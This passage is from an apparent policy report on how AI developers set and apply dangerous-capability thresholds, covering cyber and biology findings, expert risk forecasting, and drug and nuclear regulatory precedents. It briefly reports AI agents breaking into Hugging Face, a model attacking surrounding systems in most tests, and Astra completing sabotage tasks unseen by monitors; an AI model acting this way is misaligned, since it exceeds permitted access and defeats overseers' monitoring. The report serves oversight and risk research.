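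*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the wording of the cyber thresholds OpenAI published in April 2025. It called the High threshold vague and objected to the requirement that a model automate attacks, since a model might make human attackers far more capable well before it could do that. It also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but OpenAI had a model that reached it within seventeen months.

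Google DeepMind's practice partly avoids the problem with automation. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company said its cyber work focused on whether a model, built into a larger system, could make high-impact attacks cheaper. A model can do that even if people still direct every attack.

### Acting before the answer is known

A company must show that a model has the dangerous ability before ruling a threshold in, and that the model lacks it before ruling the threshold out. Often the evidence shows neither, as when a trial's margin of error runs from a trivial effect to an alarming one. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026, it called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said that companies might spend a long time in it, because evaluations may never clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones.

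In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It therefore switched on the protections designed for a model with that ability, including automatic filters on dangerous requests and tighter security against theft.

OpenAI did much the same. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards. The next month it treated its new ChatGPT agent as if the product had reached that threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

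The same happened with cyber capabilities. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and another OpenAI model scored 76% that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber.

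A developer may formally find that a model is below a threshold while being far from certain of it. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds at the time, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. But the company acknowledged in its record of policy changes that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had found the model below the threshold.

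Developers have a practical reason to act early. METR argues that filters take a team of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show danger will either release the model unprotected or delay it. But outsiders learn almost nothing about what a model can do from the label "treated as High", because it covers both a model just short of the threshold and one far beyond it. Since both get the same protections, the company also has less reason to find out which it has.

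### Mythos 5 and the threshold for novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic reached a definite finding that Claude Mythos 5 met the threshold for known weapons. It judged that the model did not meet the threshold for novel weapons, and it added protections in response to both.

Anthropic had reworded the second threshold weeks before and described the change as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text, in force from 26 May, requires that a model be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist.

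Substituting for an expert sounds harder than assisting a team, and the difference could have affected the result. In Anthropic's trials, small teams reported moderate to high uplift from Mythos 5 at most stages of planning, but every plan had critical gaps. Those results look more like assistance than substitution, though they do not prove that the model would have crossed the old threshold, which also required judgement. If a company rewords a threshold shortly before applying it, readers could reasonably expect it to publish a finding under each wording.

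The extra protections make the finding matter less. Anthropic's policy for models that cross the novel-weapons threshold is to apply filters at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of biological and chemical work. Its treatment of Mythos 5 was broadly what the policy would have required if it had found that the model crossed the threshold. But it added these protections voluntarily, and no commitment prevents it from relaxing them while its finding stands.

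### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI took less than a month to reach its decision on Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent.

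By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

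A finding like this is possible in cybersecurity because testers can watch a complete attack succeed on an isolated machine. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because its definition refers to "many" critical systems and its announcement described expert tests on two. The announcement also explained the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws without a person guiding each step, which is looser than the framework's "without human intervention". The UK AI Security Institute's later results on its hardest cyber range make the finding more convincing. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level.

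The framework had called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company's actual response was more gradual, beginning with a two-week pause in some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August the largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller training and testing continued under stricter controls. The company restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding.

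None of this clearly broke the rule, because the rule applied to models that had reached Critical, and for most of August OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. By the time it concluded that Critical had been reached, it considered its safeguards sufficient. But the April 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards to compare them with. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the levels imagined in it.

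The new protections were still substantial. Automatic monitors now check what the model does and, where possible, its reasoning. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when given a nearly impossible task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of the tests, though a model might also refrain because it recognised the test.

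OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Under pressure from testers, the model could sometimes complete sabotage tasks without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the combined safeguards good enough, again on mixed evidence.

### One missing step

Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold covers every stage from design to use. The company needs evidence about all of those stages to find that a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody can ethically collect that evidence by making a weapon. But it can find that a model has not crossed the threshold if the model fails at just one stage, or if its help there remains unproven. Such stages are easy to find in trials. Defining the threshold by a complete weapon therefore makes a finding of "not crossed" more likely, even if everyone involved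 is honest.

The effect can be strong. To use invented numbers, suppose building a weapon takes six steps, and evaluators are 90% sure, for each step, that the model could replace the expert. If the six judgements are independent, the chance that the model could manage all six is about 53% (0.9⁶). The model has probably crossed the threshold, but a sceptic can still point to doubt about any step. The real chance would be higher, because a model that can handle five difficult steps can probably handle the sixth.

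Part of this asymmetry is justified. A weapon with an essential part missing does not work, so a gap that no attacker could close lowers the risk. The argument against the asymmetry is stronger where evaluators have neither proven nor ruled out that the model can help, and where an attacker could fill the gap by hiring someone or by trial and error. In those cases, the danger could have increased greatly even if the threshold is judged "not crossed".

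Asking whether a threshold can be ruled out, rather than whether it has been reached, removes much of the bias. When OpenAI asked in August whether it could rule out Critical, it would have had to show that Astra definitely fell short at some step. A lack of proof that Astra could complete a step was not enough. Anthropic said its judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models. Had it asked whether it could rule out the novel-weapons threshold, the same evidence might well have led to the opposite conclusion.

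### Warning levels short of a weapon

One proposed remedy would keep the complete-weapon thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a trial can measure, such as how long people take to finish a stage of the work with the model, or how much an expert has to correct. Knowledge and practical execution could have separate levels. The company would commit in advance to a response to each level, so partial evidence would be a reason to add protections, and the company would have to justify doing nothing.

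Google DeepMind already has a different kind of intermediate level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. The level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks covers "significant but not severe harm". It is lower because the harm is smaller rather than because the attacker has made less progress, so the company still has to judge whether an attack would follow.

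The company's alert thresholds are closer to the proposal. If a model reaches one but the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company move a threshold because the result is unwelcome.

Noise in small trials is a serious problem for any such scheme. In Anthropic's trials of written laboratory protocols, biologists did better with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6. The older model would have triggered a warning level set at six critical errors and the newer one would not have, perhaps only because the groups were so small.

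Using several warning levels also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless model had a 10% chance of setting off each of five independent warnings, it would set off at least one about 41% of the time. A threshold that requires a complete weapon has the opposite bias, toward missing real dangers. Anthropic has found it hard to calibrate early warnings. An early version of its policy called for a sixfold safety margin as models grew, but the company reported in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods.

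Much of the harm from false alarms falls on people doing useful work. METR warns that filters that wrongly block scientific questions will do more harm as models become more useful to science. Cybersecurity already provides an example. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits will stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt some work unrelated to security. A restriction can increase the danger if it hinders defenders more than attackers.

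These objections apply mainly to warnings that trigger strict restrictions. A low-level warning could instead trigger a larger trial or closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, which would inconvenience legitimate users little. A higher-level warning could trigger filters, and METR expects developers who introduce them early to have time to reduce the filters' mistakes. People would still need to use judgement to set the levels, but they could debate them before anyone knew which model would cross them.

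### Who checks the company's judgement

Outside review is mostly optional under the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic requires it for a periodic risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. A finding about biological weapons would not by itself trigger a review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions, and outside testing depends on whether the company thinks a release warrants it and whether suitable testers are available.

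When Anthropic commissions a full review, the terms are fairly strong. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see a version of the report with almost nothing removed. They can publish their criticisms, including those of Anthropic's conduct, but not confidential information such as trade secrets or national security matters. They can also say whether a passage removed from the public version was material to their disagreement with the company. But they have 30 days to comment, so the public may not see their view until after the company has acted.

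Both companies gave outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

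OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Such access could answer questions that published system cards leave open, such as whether staff disagreed about a threshold or reworded it with a particular model in mind. Delaying a report could matter as much as redacting it, because the model may already be in public use when the report appears. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, these evaluators depend on the company's agreement and can only report what they find.

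This check is even weaker for biological weapons, because none of the four organisations specialises in biology and the details most useful for judging a finding about weapons are often too dangerous to publish. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can examine secret material and employ the relevant specialists, but they cannot publish all the evidence for their conclusions either.

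## How much can expert judgement supply?

No safe experiment can show how many people would try to misuse a model or how much damage they would do, so researchers ask specialists and forecasters for estimates and combine them. In 2025 the median expert on one panel thought the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. Some forecasts of this kind can now be compared with what happened. Forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, and models matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than forecasters expected.

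### How a panel produces a number

Most expert elicitation descends from the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s and nuclear regulators have long relied on. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Panellists read the same briefing and privately write their estimates and reasons. An organiser circulates an anonymous summary, and the panellists revise their answers, often more than once. Three rounds typically take three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

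A pilot by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, shows the steps on a small scale. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI would help criminals attack a large company. They split the problem into six quantities: the number of groups that would try, how often each would try, the chance of success at each of three stages given success at the earlier ones, and the damage from a successful attack. Multiplying the six gives the expected damage per year. The panel worked on only one stage, the creation of malicious software. Professional forecasters had already given a group without AI a 25% chance of succeeding at it.

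Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. The researchers then discarded answers from two who had misread what they were asked. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that meaningful estimates need experts who know both the field at risk and AI development, and that few people do. Larger panels exist, such as the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but prioritising broad risks takes less specialised knowledge than estimating one stage of an attack.

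Panellists in the pilot imagined that a particular hacking puzzle was the hardest a model could solve, then estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model. They did this for five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and panellists did not have to agree. One panellist entered 75% for the easiest puzzle, where everyone else had said 25% to 35%, and changed it to 30% after the discussion.

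The panel estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The width of that last range is largely due to disagreement between two discussion groups. One thought such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the other thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks. Since each group had talked only among itself, the result may have depended partly on who was in which group.

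In its later work, SaferAI asks each expert for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that this format reduces overconfidence.

The method used to combine the experts' answers can matter more than any single expert. Suppose five people put a yearly risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%, nearly eight times as high. The mean comes mostly from the 10% answer, but the median would be the same if that answer had been 90%. SaferAI avoids choosing between the two at this stage. Its software repeatedly picks an expert at random and runs a simulation with that person's answers, so the disagreement remains visible in the spread of results.

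### Scoring the forecasters

Researchers can check a panel's accuracy by including questions whose answers will soon be known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores 0.04, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, researchers can also check calibration, for example whether events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

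Accuracy scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, another puts it at 1.5%, and none occurs, both get a nearly perfect score. Even 50 years without an epidemic would hardly show which estimate was better, because the chance of such a run is 86% on the first estimate and 47% on the second. Researchers therefore score forecasters on other questions and hope that their skill carries over to rare disasters.

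The best evidence on expert judgement comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the scores could not show whose risk estimates to trust. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which supports combining forecasts. But individuals did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

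### Estimates for cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each person in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five experts with different backgrounds.

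The AI of 2025 raised the expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, the estimated losses fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline data had. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the details of the study support that advice. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it. Another gave the same answer regardless of how capable the imagined model was. The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the imagined model became more capable.

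The simulated experts are so far a weak substitute for human ones. On the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these numbers together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in losses could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, as expected when one AI model simulates all five.

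Lorenz and Fritz report better results for AI panels on questions with known answers. Their panels used other agents' scores to predict how well an AI agent would do on a cybersecurity benchmark. For the two leading models they tested, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of about five percentage points. Yet the ranges the AI panellists considered plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting one score from a list of similar scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do.

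Some cyber forecasts can be scored later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly, and to $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The FBI's figures will show whether the predicted total was about right, but not how much of the losses AI caused.

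*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, while biology panels have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

### The 2025 epidemic study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports these medians for the experts.

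| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models on their own servers and protect them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law would require synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is useful evidence that specialists consider both measures worthwhile, but the panel was asked to assume that they were in place and did not test how well they would work.

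The median risk estimate is slightly lower for an AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a virus (1.25%) than for one that does well on a written test (1.5%), even though the first should be far more dangerous. The difference is probably noise, since every panellist had to judge many hypothetical situations. This suggests treating the two figures as the same answer, roughly a four- or fivefold increase.

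### A risk estimate taken apart

Righetti's report for GovAI put the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group at 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it. The report shows how it reached these estimates, dividing potential attackers into three groups. In the table, the first number in a cell is the estimate without AI and the second is the estimate with it. The last column is the product of the others.

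| Group | People | Could make the virus | Would get past other obstacles | Would try each year, per million | Attacks per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 6 → 12 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 1.6 → 34 |
| Others with the means | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.5 → 10 |

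That makes about 8 attacks per thousand years without AI and 57 with it. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, which gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. The published figures differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each input from a range. Trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the attacks without AI, but graduates account for 60% of the attacks with it.

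The scenario starts from a trial in which AI raises the graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%. If only that rate changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.47%, which is about a third of the scenario's full increase. The rest of the increase comes from assumptions that such a trial would not test. Righetti supposes that the same AI would double the biologists' success rate and multiply everyone else's by ten, and that twice as many graduates and others would try once they knew it was easier. If all the success rates rise but the number of people trying stays the same, the yearly chance is 0.69%.

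The inputs multiply, so raising two together increases the estimated deaths far more than raising either alone. In Righetti's own simulations, yearly deaths stay below 10,000 if the graduates' success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share who would try rises to one in a million. With both changes, they exceed 100,000.

Righetti's headline figures are 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, or 12,000 extra deaths. Dividing either annual figure by the corresponding probability gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, but the report's table of inputs lists 2.5 million. This is probably because the headline figures are medians of the simulation results, while 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. Multiplying the listed inputs directly gives about 24,300 extra deaths a year. This higher figure is closer to what a decision-maker concerned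 with expected harm needs, because expected harm is an average.

The largest epidemics strongly influence that average. Most of the historical estimates Righetti compared imply between 1 and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but excluding epidemics that killed more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

The 11 reviewers estimated a smaller effect from AI than the similar-looking medians suggest. Their combined median rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000, an increase half as large as Righetti's. The median for the six subject experts alone rose from 5,000 to 7,000. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

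### Two forecasts that events have tested

Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
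| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. The virologists were the furthest off, mainly because they expected too much of novices with or without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

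Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded in the trial, so the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. Forecasts of 16% or more were therefore too high for novices in those conditions. But the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the success rate, which is roughly what the superforecasters expected.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. METR found it very useful to have predictions recorded in advance. Without them, it would be hard to tell how many experts the result had surprised.

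The forecasters also predicted the AI group's success rate if someone repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. For 2026, half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%, a range barely wider than the 1.3 percentage points that one extra success among 77 volunteers would add. They had all just seen the same result and one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Newer models no longer give some of the bad advice behind the volunteers' failures, which is a reason to expect a higher success rate than they forecast.

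Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI capabilities, underestimating how quickly they would improve. Most participants in the 2025 epidemic study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%.

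Neither kind of panellist is reliably better. Superforecasters were the most accurate about the laboratory trial and the least accurate about the progress of AI, possibly because they tend to expect little change, which works well until something changes quickly. Both groups seem to have underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise and overestimated how much a given level of AI would help a beginner in the laboratory. These errors partly offset each other in a risk estimate, but nobody can count on them to cancel out.

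The early success on the virology test also casts doubt on the study's conditional estimates. Its experts had said that this achievement would put the risk at 1.5%. But after o3 had passed the test, the panel that forecast the Active Site trial gave an initial median of 0.3% for a very similar event in the same year. The comparison is imperfect because the panels included different people and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, people may raise their risk estimates more when they imagine a striking result than when it happens.

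### Is a doubtful number better than none?

Critics can fairly object to the makeup of these panels. The 2025 epidemic study recruited some of its experts from workshops on AI and biosecurity and from biosecurity think tanks, and people who choose that work may worry about these risks more than other biologists do. A fifth of the experts SaferAI invited had the time and interest to take part, which left a panel of nine. Righetti deliberately invited people with differing published views, which helps, but a panel of six is too small to represent a field.

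Panellists may also share a mistaken assumption, which averaging their answers would not remove. Righetti's reviewers all entered their numbers into the same six-part model. They could depart from its result at the end, and several did. But a route to disaster that the model leaves out, such as one involving a well-funded group, would be missing from everyone's answer.

A figure such as 1.05% also looks far more exact than it is, since Righetti gives a very wide range for it and an even wider one for yearly deaths. Older surveys also give reason for doubt. Specialists surveyed in 2005 estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years. Righetti cites a review by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, which noted that checking predictions of such rare events against the past reveals little about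 how accurate the predictions are.

The case for using estimates like these is that decisions about dangerous models contain them whether or not anyone writes them down. A company that releases a model without biological filters has in effect judged that few enough people would try to misuse it, or that those who tried would fail. Stating that judgement in words instead of numbers makes it vague. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in the epidemic study, says in an article from Harvard Kennedy School that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, so someone who uses it can never be clearly wrong.

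When experts put numbers on their judgements, readers can find where they disagree with an estimate. Someone who doubts that AI would tempt more people to attempt an attack can change only that input in Righetti's model and see the yearly risk fall from 1.1% to about 0.7%, while someone who thinks a trial has overstated novices' abilities can change a different input. Estimating each input also helps show which research would be most useful. Righetti judges the evidence fairly good on the number of potential attackers and the severity of epidemics, but poor on how many people would try and whether a virus they made would spread. After SaferAI's pilot, its researchers recommended more uplift studies because the experts had disagreed mostly about what a benchmark score meant for a real attack.

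This is a good argument for making estimates, but a weaker one for using them as limits. A panel can help a developer compare two safeguards, since many of the uncertain inputs are the same for both. But it cannot establish that a model keeps the yearly risk below 1% when its estimate ranges from 0.15% to 13%.

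## Who must prove what when a hazard cannot be tested?

When an estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, the decision whether to restrict an AI model also depends on who has to prove their case and how strong their evidence must be. Regulators of drugs, nuclear reactors and high-containment laboratories faced this problem decades ago, because nobody may infect volunteers with smallpox or melt down a reactor as a test. They accepted substitutes for direct tests, usually with conditions. Courts have had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it acts against a suspected danger, and researchers now disagree about how much AI policy should require.

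### Drugs approved without proof in people

In the United States, a company normally has to show in human trials that a drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made an exception in 2002 for treatments against lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents. Under this Animal Rule, it can approve a drug that has worked only in animals, provided that human trials would be unethical and no accident or attack has given researchers a chance to study it. The FDA's *Animal Rule Summary* lists four conditions:

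- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
- The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as people would, or in a single species that scientists know well enough to predict the human response.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
- Data from animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

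If the evidence meets these conditions, the company need only show that the drug is "reasonably likely" to help people. It must still test the drug's safety in humans and plan to study its benefits if an emergency makes that possible. Patients must receive a notice that the evidence of benefit came from animals. A company cannot use the rule if another route to approval is open.

The FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products; Evidence Needed to Demonstrate Effectiveness* (2002) explains the conditions. One commenter wanted the agency to drop the first condition because it is hard to say when scientists understand something reasonably well. The FDA acknowledged that it does not generally require an explanation of how a drug works if the drug has been tested in people, and that quinine and the first smallpox vaccine came into use before scientists accepted that germs cause disease. It still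 kept the condition for drugs tested only in animals. The difference makes sense because doctors can use a drug that has worked in people without knowing why it works, but when a drug has worked only in animals, understanding the mechanism is one of the main reasons to expect it to work in humans.

Another commenter wanted the FDA to accept repeated studies in one species more readily. The agency replied that countless treatments had helped animals and then failed in people. It worried that animal results might not predict the human response, and repeating a study in the same species would not resolve that.

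Benchmarks have the same limitation. Running a virology test ten times gives a more reliable score but adds no evidence that the score predicts success at dangerous work. A laboratory trial is closer to testing in a second species, because it can fail in different ways from a written test. Evidence about AI and biology would probably not meet the FDA's first condition, since nobody has a well-supported explanation of how a good score leads to practical success. In the Active Site study, volunteers with models that outscored virologists finished the laboratory work no more often than volunteers without them.

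The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists 17 products approved in this way since 2003, counting different forms of the same drug once. Researchers have since partly checked one of them, the smallpox drug tecovirimat, approved in 2018. It had reduced deaths in monkeys and several other kinds of animal infected with viruses related to smallpox. When mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, began spreading internationally in 2022, researchers could give the drug to patients. The review *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reports that four randomised trials found no benefit over a placebo. One of them, with 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, found neither faster healing nor fewer deaths.

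The trial results are a reason to be less confident in the approval, because consistent success in animals did not carry over to a closely related human disease. They do not show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox, since the trials mainly measured how fast skin lesions healed, whereas the animal studies measured survival. *Monkeypox Virus*, another review, notes that secondary analyses suggest the drug helps patients treated early and helps prevent severe illness, though a new trial would need to confirm this.

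The FDA can tolerate this uncertainty partly because the people who would take a stockpiled drug have few or no alternatives. If the drug turns out not to work, the government has wasted money and people have trusted a treatment that could not help them. But a mistaken finding that an AI model is harmless could create a new danger. The same quality of evidence may therefore be good enough to approve a last-resort drug and too weak to clear a model for release.

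### Calculating an accident that had never happened

American officials wanted indirect evidence about nuclear reactors for a different reason. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, but it had no accident rate to cite because the kind of meltdown people feared had never happened. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC instead spent three years and $3 million calculating the probability. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, directed the work with Saul Levine of the AEC's staff. The results came out in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study.

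The team used fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of cooling water, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first fault and works forwards through what could happen next. Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, so they can combine those rates into a probability for an accident nobody has seen.

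The arithmetic is easy to get badly wrong. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed (the numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the chance of losing all cooling rises to about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who overlooked the fire would have underestimated that chance by a factor of about 11.

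Critics found problems of this kind in the study, and in 1977 the NRC, by then the regulator, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The study dealt poorly with single causes that disable several parts at once, which would make its estimates too low, but it also ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make them too high. The reviewers were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error.

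They also criticized how the study presented its results. The calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could not check them properly, and the executive summary, the part most policymakers read, did not make the uncertainty clear. In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticisms and disavowed the summary. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this as a "partial rejection" of the study.

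Two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to meltdown risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect those findings. The agency had neglected some of the study's most useful results while people argued about its estimate of the overall probability, which was less reliable than its other results. One accident could not show whether that estimate was right, but it showed that the method could find real weaknesses, and the NRC gradually returned to using the method.

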